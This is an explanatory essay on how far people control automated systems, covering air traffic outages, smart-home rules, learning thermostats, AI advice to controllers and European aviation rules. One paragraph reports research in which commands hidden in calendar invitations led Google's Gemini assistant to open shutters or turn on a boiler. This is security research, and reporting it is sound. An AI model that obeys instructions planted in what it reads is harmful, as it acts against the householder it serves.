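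The outage lasted a minute and a half, but its effects lasted months. Several controllers took leave to recover from the stress, which worsened an existing shortage. Delays and cancellations mounted, and United Airlines cut 35 round trips a day from its Newark schedule. The FAA later limited the airport to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour while a runway was under repair, and to 34 of each at other times. The runway work and the shortage of controllers contributed to these limits, so the outage did not cause all the lost flights.

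### A cloud outage in the bedroom

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, games, messaging services and household devices. Amazon attributed the fault to the automation that maintained the internet address of a large database. One program was running late and replaced a new address record with an old one. Another program then deleted the old record because it was out of date. That left the database with no address, and the automation could not repair the record.

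Engineers restored it by hand in under three hours. By then other services that relied on the database had fallen behind, and their attempts to catch up overloaded them. Amazon's engineers did much the same as the air traffic planners, restricting new requests until the systems could cope. Full recovery took about 15 hours.

Some owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled beds could not change the temperature, and a few complained that their beds were stuck too hot or in a raised position. Amazon's Alexa voice assistant failed for many users, so some alarms did not go off, and people could not use it to operate lights, plugs or door locks. They could still open locks that had a key or keypad by hand. Owners could unplug an affected bed, but they could not repair the fault because it was outside the bedroom.

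Eight Sleep soon added a mode that lets a phone control the bed directly by Bluetooth when the cloud is unavailable. The bed's hardware could always receive commands from across the room, but the company had not given users a way to send them. This supports Grote's view that designers decide how much influence a user has.

### When manual work is enough

None of these cases is evidence that people can do the computer's work until it recovers. NATS's staff could enter less than a tenth of the usual number of plans, which was enough only because EUROCONTROL held back most of the traffic. They also had hours of stored data to work from while they arranged the restrictions. Without it, aircraft would have kept arriving faster than staff could update their details.

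Reducing demand would have made little difference at Zurich, where the controller had three aircraft to handle. Manual control was the right fallback there, but it needed a second person watching, which keeping both controllers in the room during the technical work would have provided. By the time the remaining controller realised that the telephones had failed, it was too late to call the other one back. At Newark there was no time for either remedy during the outage. The FAA's later limits reduced the number of aircraft that another failure could affect.

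The people who first notice a fault are often different from those who limit the damage. A controller can keep aircraft apart within a sector, but only flow managers can stop hundreds of others from taking off. Only Amazon, not its customers, could slow the requests reaching its servers. A fallback plan therefore has to authorize someone to turn demand away early, even though that person may later have to explain why flights were cancelled over a ten-minute fault. NATS waited more than two hours before restricting traffic, which was reasonable given its stored data but left less margin if the repair took longer.

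### The disturbances that nobody investigates

These cases are on record because something went badly wrong, so they show how containment fails but not how often it succeeds. To estimate that, someone would also have to count the disturbances that operators contained.

According to the British review, the software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before one contained this combination of waypoints, and staff routinely corrected the small number of plans that it rejected. The failure rate per plan is a poor guide to the risk, because this one plan stopped the processing of all the others.

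Uneventful nights can also be misleading. Controllers at Zurich had worked alone at night for years without a collision. In May 2001, the controller who was later on duty during the Überlingen accident let two aircraft get too close while working a sector alone. The company held a 30-minute discussion, kept no record of it and added a distance scale to its radar screens. That scale was among the functions unavailable in fallback mode on the night of the collision.

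The NTSB's investigation of the 2025 collision at Washington produced a larger count. Between October 2021 and December 2024, an airliner and a helicopter near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. None ended in a collision. In many, the pilots could see each other and were passing as planned. In others, a controller may have stepped in, or the aircraft may have missed each other by luck.

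A count of this kind cannot measure how well operators contain faults unless it also records who noticed the problem, how much time was left and what would have happened if nobody had acted. Even then it would miss some faults. The staff Shorrock and Straeter interviewed said duplicate equipment usually took over before controllers noticed anything, so an operator's log would mostly contain failures that this equipment had not handled.

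## Do people control homes full of connected devices?

People can usually override one connected device in their home, but they often cannot tell why several devices acted together as they did. The person who installs the devices tends to have more control than everyone else in the home. Air traffic services record at least some of their disturbances, but hardly anyone does this at home, so the evidence on homes comes from surveys, laboratory tests and a few small field studies.

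### A forecast from 2004

In 2002 the Swiss Center for Technology Assessment commissioned a study of what pervasive computing might do to people and the environment, before companies had built much of it. Hilty, Som and Köhler (2004) reported the results in *Assessing the Human, Social, and Environmental Risks of Pervasive Computing*. Two expert workshops produced a list of 23 potential risks. The researchers thought too little was known to calculate probabilities, so they ranked the risks by whether society could reverse the harm, how long it would take to appear, whether it would cause conflict and whether it would burden future generations. They ended up with five groups of risks, two of which were radiation and damage to the environment.

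Three of the researchers' concerns were about control. First, complex systems would often behave differently from what users reasonably expected, and would seem unpredictable even if an engineer could in theory predict them. This would cause more stress as people came to depend on the systems. Second, people might have to use the technology because the alternatives had disappeared, or have no choice of supplier because one company's standard had become dominant. Third, the researchers expected that after a fault it would usually be impossible to isolate the cause among all the interacting hardware, programs and data.

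Jürgen Bohn and colleagues made a related point the same year, in a passage that Nova (2006) quotes in *Risk evaluation of pervasive computing*. Anyone who picks up a telephone and hears no dialling tone knows at once that it is not working, but people could no longer count on noticing a smart object's failure so easily.

The forecast about choice has only partly come true in the home. Shops still sell ordinary lamps and kettles, but people who buy a connected device may depend on its maker's servers, as owners of heated beds found in the October 2025 cloud outage. The concern about unpredictability is better supported. Tom Hargreaves and colleagues (2018) followed ten British households through a nine-month trial of smart home technology. Learning to use it took a lot of time and effort, and the households had little help. Ten households are too few to show how common the problem is, but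 these people had agreed to join a trial, so they were probably more willing than most to make the effort.

### Less control, but more popular

People do not necessarily mind having less control. Barkhuus and Dey (2003), in *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control Away from the User?*, compared three ways for a device to adapt to its user's situation. A phone that should not ring in meetings illustrates the difference:

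- With personalisation, the owner sets the phone's behaviour in advance, for instance to stay silent from ten to eleven.
- With passive context-awareness, the phone detects the meeting and tells the owner, who decides whether to silence it.
- With active context-awareness, the phone detects the meeting and silences itself.

Barkhuus and Dey expected people to prefer personalisation. Participants felt less in control in the two context-aware groups but still preferred those versions. The researchers concluded that people will accept a lot of automation as long as it is useful enough to make up for the lost control. In a passage quoted in Nova's *User experience of automation on context-aware applications* (2007), they also warned that users who liked an active service at first might become frustrated and turn it off.

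*Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users*, a thesis by Ashraf Khalil, found in its feasibility study that people were willing to let a phone change its own settings and felt no loss of control. This may be because silencing a phone is minor and easy to undo.

Preferring the automatic version may also be rational. Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, describes the paradox that people are supposed to gain control of their surroundings by giving it to machines. Grote defines control as influence over an outcome, so someone whose rooms are always at the right temperature may have more control than someone who has to keep adjusting a dial. But Brey argues that this works only if the device is nearly always right about what its user wants, is easy to correct and does not serve anyone else's interests, and he doubts that real products will meet all three conditions. Barkhuus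 and Dey measured how much control people felt they had, and we cannot infer from that whether people could have corrected a mistake.

### Two harmless rules in one room

Many people automate their homes with trigger-action rules, such as "if the door opens, turn on the light". The best-known service for writing them is IFTTT ("If This Then That"), which connects household devices with one another and with online services. Its users call the rules applets, and used to call them recipes.

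Suppose daylight gives a living room 190 lux on a cloudy afternoon. (Lux measures how much light falls on a surface.) The owner has written two rules:

- If the light falls below 200 lux, turn on the lamp.
- If the light rises above 300 lux, close the blinds, to keep glare off the television.

The lamp comes on and adds 150 lux, which raises the reading from 190 to 340. The blinds then close and shut out the daylight, leaving only the lamp's 150 lux, so the room is darker than it was before the lamp came on. Each rule worked as the owner wrote it. The connection is easy to miss because neither rule mentions the device the other controls, and the lamp affects the blinds only through the light in the room.

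Wenbo Ding and Hongxin Hu (2018) examined 185 official apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation system, and found 162 possible chains in which one app could set off another through physical conditions such as heat or light. They judged 37 of the chains highly risky. For example, if one app turns on a heater, another might open a window when the room gets warm, which could let in a burglar. The chains occur only in homes that use the right combination of apps, so the count does not show how many homes are at risk.

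### Predicting what a rule will do

Writing a rule for a connected home is fairly easy, but predicting exactly what it will do is harder. Blase Ur and colleagues (2014) had 226 people write rules for an imaginary smart home and found that even beginners quickly learned to combine several triggers or actions. Justin Huang and Maya Cakmak (2015) found that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently. One source of confusion is the difference between an event, such as a door opening, and a state, such as a door being open. Someone who writes "if the door opens, turn on the light" may expect the light to go off when the door closes, but the rule does not include that instruction.

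Will Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) identified ten kinds of bug in trigger-action rules, including timing errors and false expectations about how rules work. They then showed 153 people ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked what would happen. For most kinds of bug, people were worse at predicting the result when the bug was present.

Those participants had the rules in front of them and knew they were taking a test. People at home may have forgotten a rule they wrote a year ago, or may not know the rules written by someone they live with. But they know what they want from their own homes and can watch what happens, which should help them find some mistakes. The results support what Hilty and colleagues expected, because people mispredicted what these rules would do even though the rules are completely predictable in theory.

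### How many rules are unsafe?

A single rule can also cause harm by passing on private information or by letting a stranger set off an action. Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, looked for both problems in about 19,000 IFTTT rules. They labelled each trigger and action by who could find out about it and who could cause it. They counted a rule as potentially unsafe if it passed information to a wider group than before, or if it let people the owner had less reason to trust set off its action. One rule, for instance, changed the wallpaper on the owner's phone whenever a new photo appeared in a section of the online forum Reddit, so anyone allowed to post there could choose the wallpaper.

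By this test, Surbatovich and colleagues found 49.9% of the rules potentially unsafe. The possible harms ranged from embarrassment to physical damage and computer attacks.

The labels ignore who uses a rule and for what, so the count does not mean that half of all users are in danger. *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020), a later study by several of the same researchers, examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed. Significantly fewer of these rules posed a realistic risk to the person who installed them than the earlier work had suggested. Most participants were unconcerned even after the researchers explained what could go wrong. With only 28 people, the study gives at best a rough idea of the risk, but it is a better guide to everyday danger than the 2017 figure.

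It also found that many of the rules monitored family, friends and neighbours, who might not realise it, a problem the earlier method had missed. These people had not installed the rules, so the owners' lack of concern is weak evidence that the rules were acceptable to everyone they affected.

The owners' lack of concern may also depend on how researchers ask about it. Saeidi, Calvert and colleagues (2020), in *If This Context Then That Concern*, surveyed 386 people about IFTTT rules for the home. People became more concerned when prompted to think about particular circumstances, such as where a device was and who could see what it did. Few people are likely to think about these when they install a rule with a couple of taps.

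### Asking the house why

Explanations could help people find the cause of an unwanted result. Lim, Dey and Avrahami found that "why" answers, which explain why a system did something, improved understanding and trust. They also tested "why not" answers, which explain why a system did not behave differently. In the living room, a "why" answer might be that the lamp came on because the light was below 200 lux, and a "why not" answer might be that it did not stay off because the light was not at least 200 lux. People who received "why not" answers understood the system less well than those who received "why" answers, but they still performed adequately when tested.

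The difference is useful for designers because householders often want to know why something did not happen. It suggests that software should display what did happen and why, even when someone asks a "why not" question.

Asking "why" about the blinds would reveal only that the light had passed 300 lux, so the owner would then have to ask why the light had risen. Software could explain both at once if it kept a single log for devices from every manufacturer and included the information that lamps affect light sensors.

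### Language models in charge of the house

A language-model assistant lets people say what they want instead of writing rules. *SimuHome* (2025) tested 11 models as assistants on 600 tasks in a simulated home where devices changed conditions such as temperature over time. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 54% of the tasks. The models did well on simple requests but had trouble inferring unstated wishes, checking what a device was doing and, especially, scheduling.

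*HomeBench* (2025) included requests that the home could not carry out, such as a command for a device it did not have. When one instruction contained several such requests, GPT-4o never gave a fully correct response. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so this result probably overstates today's error rate.

Even an assistant that gets 99% of commands right will make about two mistakes a week if someone gives it 30 commands a day. A householder can see that the wrong lamp is on and correct it in seconds, but may not find out until morning that the assistant left the back door unlocked. Neither benchmark included people trying to notice and undo mistakes, so the scores are weak evidence of how much control a householder would have.

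These assistants can also take instructions from strangers. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid commands in calendar invitations. When the owner asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming appointments, it read the hidden commands, which could make it open the shutters or turn on the boiler. Google added defences after the researchers reported the problem.

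Better models would not remove every difficulty. Brey argued in 2006 that a device that guesses its owner's wishes badly will act against them, while one that guesses very well may reason in ways too complex to explain. If its guess differs from what the owner thinks they want, the owner has to decide whether to trust the device or themselves. A language model can explain its actions in plain words, but a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for what it did. This hardly matters for most household decisions, because the owner can overrule the assistant. It matters more if the assistant is making purchases or the owner has stopped checking what it does.

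### Technology paternalism

Some critics object to devices that override their owners' wishes. In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) coined that term for machines that restrict people, supposedly for their own good. In *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007) quote their definition, "uncontrolled autonomous action of machines that cannot be overruled by object owners". In *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, Nova (2008) repeats the everyday example of a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. As a remedy, Spiekermann and Pallas suggested a general "right for the last word", which would let people overrule the machine.

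The obvious reply is that people choose convenience freely. They buy connected devices because they find them useful, and they can return them or switch them off. Barkhuus and Dey's results support this, since their participants preferred the services that gave them less control. People also put technology to their own uses. Kinder and colleagues found in their fieldwork on British road maintenance that both managers and workers used health and safety arguments to further their own aims. Managers might see satellite tracking in the vans as a safety measure, while drivers might see it as a means of control, a toy or a status symbol.

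A dispute in Colorado tested this reply. On a hot day in August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy took control of about 22,000 customers' thermostats for several hours to reduce the load on the grid. Some customers told the television station Denver7 that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C) and that they could not lower the temperature. They had joined the programme voluntarily, in exchange for a $100 credit and $25 a year. They could normally override the company's adjustments, but not in an emergency.

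It seems fair to hold customers to such a bargain if they understood it, since the scheme would do little good in an emergency if everyone could opt out. An absolute right to override the thermostat would therefore be too strong. But customers who have been able to override it every summer may reasonably have forgotten the exception. The company could have reminded them at the start of each summer and set a maximum indoor temperature.

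The free-choice reply is weaker when one person makes the choice and another lives with the result. Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner (2019) studied 18 people in shared smart homes and found that whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Weyer mentions a "virtual dad" that monitors a daughter's driving to discourage risks and keep the insurance cheap. The daughter did not freely choose this monitoring, though her parent did. In public places there may be no choice at all. BigBrotherAwards' *Technology Paternalism* (2024), the citation for a German award that publicly criticizes threats to privacy and freedom, objects to a door alarm on new ICE 4 trains that startles every passenger, including those not getting on or off.

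Choice also requires people to know what they are choosing. Brey expected devices to mix their users' interests with those of companies, for example by recommending a holiday because a travel firm had paid for the suggestion. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* argues that people may not notice when opaque AI restricts them, and so may never feel what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist a restriction. If so, low numbers of complaints and returned products are weak evidence that people accept the restrictions.

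### The people who run the grid

Homes that adjust their own power use also change the work of power plant and grid operators. In 2011 Mary Cummings, who had studied how many drones one person can supervise, warned that designers of smart energy systems were paying too little attention to these operators. Besides watching their own plant, they would have to predict how thousands of customers and their devices would respond to prices and weather. More automation would not necessarily reduce their workload, and each extra layer would make it harder to see what the system was doing. In the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America, operators could not see or understand the critical state of neighbouring grids.

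Sensible choices at home can add up to a problem for the grid. Suppose 100,000 homes each have a two-kilowatt water heater, and a fifth of the heaters are on at any moment, drawing 40 megawatts in total. If software in every home delays heating until a cheap tariff starts at midnight, all the heaters may come on at once and draw 200 megawatts. Each household saves money and gets the hot water it wanted, but the grid operator has to find another 160 megawatts within seconds.

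In this case the remedy is simple, because the heaters can start at different times. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers for electric cars to add a random delay of up to ten minutes. The delay gives the operator time to respond, and the owner can still cancel it. The rule works as long as most owners leave the delay on, and they have little reason to cancel it when the car will be parked all night.

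Operators also need to be able to intervene when the automation's plan is poor. Cummings cited an experiment in which software planned searches for five unmanned vehicles. The vehicles found over 20% more targets when a person could adjust the plans than when the software worked alone. These were simulated military searches, so the result may not apply to electricity. Earlier research also found that too much intervention could make such a system perform worse. The experiment is still a good reason to give grid operators displays that show what home devices are likely to do next, as well as how much power they are using now.

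## Does learning make a system harder to control?

Learning makes a system harder to control mainly when it continues or resumes after people have started using the system. A learned model that has stopped changing may be impossible to interpret, but people can get used to it as they do to other complicated machines. For example, a grid operator can plan more easily for thousands of thermostats whose behavior is fixed than for thermostats whose behavior changes every week.

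### Frozen, updated and still learning

Suppose a manufacturer trains a model on data from thousands of homes to decide how early the heating must come on for a house to be warm by seven. If the model stops learning when the thermostat goes on sale, the thermostat is still less transparent than a timer, because nobody can find the reason for a 5.40 start in the model's numbers. But the same inputs produce the same start time, so after a winter the owner knows roughly what to expect. The owner can also override the model as easily as a timer.

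A frozen model can still become less accurate as conditions change, which engineers call model drift. If the owner insulates the loft, the model may keep starting the heating too early. Overseers in the systemic layer that Gaube and colleagues describe can watch for this and have the model retrained.

If the manufacturer retrains the model and sends out a new version every few months, each update makes part of the owner's experience out of date, so the system becomes less predictable to the owner. The owner also has less influence over the system if they cannot refuse the update or go back to the old version.

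A thermostat that keeps learning in the home puts all three conditions of control at risk. Any explanation of its behaviour may soon be wrong, and its behaviour may never settle. Less obviously, the owner's influence is also at risk, because turning the heating down tonight gives the thermostat data about what to do tomorrow, whether or not the owner intended that.

Imagine a thermostat that moves its stored setting halfway towards whatever its owner last chose. The stored evening setting is 20°C, and one evening the owner turns it down to 17°C for a guest. The next evening the thermostat sets the temperature to 18.5°C. The owner turns it back up to 20°C, but the evening after that the thermostat sets it to 19.25°C, and the owner has to correct it again.

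| Model | Transparency | Predictability | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Low | Improves with experience, unless conditions change | Much as with other software |
| Updated now and then | Low | Drops after each update | Lower if the user cannot refuse or undo an update |
| Still learning | Low, and explanations go out of date | May never settle | Each action may also change later behaviour |

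### When a better model makes a worse team

An update can do harm even if the new model is more accurate. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). In their experiment, people worked with a program for 150 rounds and had to learn when it was likely to be wrong to do well. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. The update helped when the new version kept the old one's strengths, but when it made mistakes in different situations, the teams did worse than teams that had kept the old version.

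Bansal and colleagues measure this property as

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

Suppose software advises a controller on 100 conflicts. The old version is right about 80 and wrong about 20, all involving climbing aircraft. The controller has learned this, so they follow the advice for level aircraft and work out the climbing ones without it. If the controller makes no mistakes, the team gets all 100 right.

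The new version is right about 85 conflicts, 68 of the 80 with level aircraft and 17 of the 20 with climbing aircraft. Its compatibility is 68 / 80 = 0.85. A controller who keeps to the old habit now follows 12 pieces of bad advice, so the team gets 88 conflicts right instead of 100. If the new version had kept all 80 old successes and added five climbing cases, it would also have been 85% accurate, but its compatibility would have been 1 and the team would still have got all 100 right.

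Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for mistakes that the old version did not make, but this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In simulated updates for three high-stakes fields, Bansal and colleagues found that developers could choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility, and that simply retraining on more data could leave compatibility surprisingly low. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to each user to try to improve this trade-off. In one dataset, the best personalised method improved it by about 4% for some groups of users and 60% for another, but several of the methods made it worse for some groups.

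The experiment is convincing evidence that an update can disrupt people's use of a program, because their performance fell even though the program became more accurate, which is hard to explain any other way. But performance stabilised again as people learned where the new version failed. They could learn this quickly because the program was wrong in about one round out of seven. Software fit for air traffic control would fail far less often, so controllers might take years to notice that it now failed in different situations. They might also never have learned where the old version failed, and would then have less to unlearn.

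### Living with a learning thermostat

The Nest, released in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It took about a week to build a schedule from its owner's adjustments and then kept revising it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, the thermostat switched to an energy-saving "away" temperature.

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households between February and September 2012. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants liked the Nest thermostat, mainly because it looked good and they could control it from a phone. They were less happy with its learning. Nine people, many of whom kept regular hours, said it remembered their settings well enough, while eight said the learning did not work well.

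Users often complained that the Nest could not distinguish an exception from a habit. One man had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the Nest treated this as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. He had been satisfied in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

Others could not tell what the Nest had learned, or whether it was still learning. One owner deleted some temporary settings from the schedule, and the Nest then stopped updating it. He never found out why and thought it was probably his fault. Another, who worked from home, found the room at about 80°F (27°C) because the Nest had switched to "away". He turned that feature off, then walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours in case it was still active. A week later he discovered the air conditioning had run all day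 in an empty house, but he still did not trust the feature enough to turn it back on.

People regained control in several ways:

- They edited the learned schedule, often to remove a clutter of small temperature changes.
- They rationed what they taught it. One man erased a schedule that was "all over the map" and from then on adjusted the temperature no more than three times a day.
- They checked the schedule and the record of energy use for anything odd, though most did this less as the novelty wore off.
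- They entered a schedule by hand. One did so because he did not want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low.

An owner who limits adjustments to a learning thermostat gives up some comfort now so that it will behave better later. An ordinary thermostat never requires this choice.

Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark an adjustment as an exception, which the thermostat would follow without learning from it. They also wanted the thermostat to give short explanations of its behavior during ordinary use, because few owners would set aside time to study it. Marking exceptions would have solved the problem with the daughter's visit, but people do not always know at the time that a change is temporary.

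The study can't show how common these problems were. Of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats, 18 were men, and most participants were affluent and good with technology, so other households might have struggled more. Learning caused only some of the trouble. The "away" mode often failed because the motion sensor could not detect the people in the house, and a thermostat with fixed rules and the same sensor would have failed too.

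Later field evidence is mostly about energy. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) compared the Nest with conventional thermostats and found that the Nest changed how people managed their heating and cooling, but only for a while. The Bonneville Power Administration and a local utility tested Nests in homes in Washington State from 2013 to 2015. According to *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, the average home saved a significant amount of energy, but savings varied widely. Some people chose more economical temperatures than before, and others chose less economical ones.

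Nest reported savings of about 20% on cooling and 16% on heating in peak seasons. It compared its thermostat with one left constantly near the extreme of each household's own range of settings, so people who already turned the heating down at night would have saved less. The company had found in trials before the launch that "users need to be in control". These energy figures don't measure whether users were in control, since a house can save energy at temperatures its occupants did not choose.

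### Advice in a controller's own style

If people lose track of a system that learns, it might help if the system learned to act as they would. Researchers have tested this with air traffic controllers. In an earlier project, Brian Hilburn and colleagues showed 16 controllers replays of their own past solutions to conflicts between aircraft, without telling them. The controllers accepted these more often and responded to them faster than solutions that did not match their style.

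The European project MAHALO then studied the effects of matching advice to the controller's own style and of explaining it. Its researchers expected explanation to matter most when the advice was unfamiliar. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls a system that acts strangely "peculiar" if the controller understands the reasons and "stupid" if the controller does not.

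Westin, Borst and colleagues report the main experiment, with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They analysed results from 32 of the controllers. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and suggested a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. Some suggestions followed the controller's own style and some followed the group's. Others came from a program that used reinforcement learning, without any controller's solutions, to avoid losses of separation with as little detour as possible.

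The explanation also varied. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest added a sentence giving the distance the software aimed to keep between the aircraft. Every controller worked through all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios.

Controllers could accept a turn as given, adjust it slightly or replace it. The results differed between the countries. In one scenario in Italy, controllers generally accepted the optimised advice as given and adjusted the personal advice. In both Swedish scenarios, they generally accepted the personal advice and often adjusted the optimised advice. The average difference, in nautical miles, between the separation the software proposed and what the controllers settled on gives an idea of how much they changed:

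| First scenario | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

This is probably because the optimised programs differed. The one used in Italy had a target separation of about 7 nautical miles between aircraft and gave advice early. The one used in Sweden had a target of more than 10, twice the legal minimum, and gave advice later. Controllers responded better to advice with a margin close to the one they normally used, regardless of where the advice came from.

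Explaining the advice had no consistent effect, but more explanation tended to make controllers less willing to accept it. Westin and colleagues think this was because controllers who knew the software's target distance could compare it with their own preference. In the second Italian scenario, at the highest level of explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to the software's typically left the separation unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 miles.

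The controllers understood what the software was trying to do, disagreed and changed it. This is good for human control, though it may disappoint a developer who wants controllers to accept the software's advice.

The effects on performance were small. Swedish controllers responded faster to personalised advice than to group advice in one scenario, and workload rose slightly in one Italian scenario when the advice was less personalised. Each run contained only one scripted conflict between two aircraft, so the experiment could not establish whether personalised advice makes busy traffic safer.

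The study also tested learning only indirectly. The researchers had too little data to train a model on each controller, so they based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers had not solved it the same way each time. The researchers fixed all the advice before the main experiment, so the results do not cover a system that keeps adapting to its user. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which fits the Swedish results better than the Italian ones.

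Software trained to personalize its advice by copying a controller may also copy the controller's blind spots. If it does, agreement between the two is weak evidence that a solution is safe.

### What European aviation rules allow

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the role it leaves to people. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) set out four broad levels. Its 2024 concept paper explains in more detail who makes the decisions at Levels 1 to 3. The air traffic examples in the table are illustrations.

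| Level | Role of people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system analyses information without any link to a decision | Sorting old traffic records |
| 1 | A person decides and acts, with help from the system | Software suggests a turn |
| 2 | The system may decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time | Software sends routine turns that a controller can stop |
| 3 | The system has authority to decide and act, while a person monitors remotely or plays no part | Software separates night traffic by itself |

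The levels do not depend on how a model learns, which EASA deals with separately. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for its first detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA told the trade magazine Halldale that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, developers would have to train models offline and introduce updates through a controlled and documented process.

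One reason to keep a model unchanged after testing is that the tests are hard to repeat. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 / *n*. Showing with that confidence that it fails less than once in ten million uses would therefore take about 30 million tests without a failure, all under realistic conditions. If the model then changes, those results apply to a version that is no longer in use.

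*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can prove a network correct across a large range of possible inputs. Mathematical proof can establish more than tests can. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. But such a proof holds only for the exact network checked, so a network would need a new proof each time it changed.

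The explanation EASA requires depends on who needs it. Controllers and pilots need information they can use in the time available, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need far more detail about how the model produced its results. In its 2024 paper, EASA accepts that it may be impossible to open the "black box" completely and asks developers to reduce the remaining risk by other means. It would also initially keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical software.

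Once a system is in service, its operator would have to define measurable indicators of performance, watch for deviations and keep records that investigators can follow. This monitoring is essential because banning a system from learning in service does not prevent drift. The controlled update process could also include a compatibility check, since a retrained model might pass every test of average accuracy and still fail in cases where controllers have learned to trust the system.

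The rules are still developing. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the November proposal as a first step, and a second proposal will connect it to existing aviation law. In June, EASA (2026) released further draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers and considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals above Level 1 before 2035.

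### Is learning only a difference of degree?

People already fail to understand much software that doesn't learn. The NATS computers that stopped in 2023 followed fixed rules, and so do the home automations whose results people mispredict. Engineers added exceptions to TCAS until they could no longer be sure what a change would do. Simple devices can also be confusing. One woman in the Nest study found her previous thermostat so hard to understand that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than change the setting. The Nest gave her more control, even though it learns.

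For frozen models this objection is largely right, at least from the user's side. A controller cannot inspect a million lines of rules or a neural network during a conflict, and in both cases has to rely on experience, training and a second source of information. As with ACAS X, the difference matters more to engineers. The NATS supplier's staff found a remedy soon after they joined the call, because people had designed each step and could follow what had happened. Engineers can retrain a faulty network, but they may not be able to identify the cause or be sure that the new version has no new faults.

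A badly planned update to ordinary software can confuse people just as much as an update to a learning system, but a programmer who changes one rule can usually tell users what is different. After retraining a model, a developer may have to test it to find out what changed, and may only be able to list cases where it behaves differently.

There is a stronger case that learning during use creates a new control problem. People can repeat an experiment on a frozen model, however opaque, and get the same answer, but an experiment on a model that learns from them may change the model. One Nest owner wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse the thermostat, and could find out only by risking it. The problem is worse when two people share a house, because each is trying to understand a thermostat that the other is also teaching.

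Designers can make a system easier to control without giving up learning. They can let the thermostat learn only within a range that the owner sets, show what it has changed, and provide buttons to pause the learning or restore last month's schedule. In a home, where mistakes usually do little harm, these measures may be enough. An air traffic service has much less reason to accept the risk of learning during operation, since it can collect the same data, retrain the model offline and tell its controllers what has changed before they next use it.

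## Who should answer for outcomes the operator could not control?

If a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its owner may be able to predict what it will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias concluded in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can then fairly be held responsible for some of the harm it does. But when automated systems have caused harm, courts have so far usually found somebody to hold responsible, though not always the operator.

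### The responsibility gap

The maker of an ordinary machine describes in a manual what the machine will do, and so hands control to the operator. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

Matthias thought learning machines upset this arrangement. Suppose the lifts in an office tower learn from passenger traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. Nobody in the building gave a command that caused the delay. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts have changed their own settings since it installed them. It may even be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors before then.

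The argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack enough of both.
3. Society cannot realistically do without such machines.

It follows that there will be harm for which nobody is responsible, and more of it as the machines spread.

The first premise is true only if "knowledge" includes what people should have found out. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) largely accept that the gap exists but point out that negligence can be blameworthy. For example, a manufacturer that never tested its lifts on a busy day cannot plead ignorance of how they would behave.

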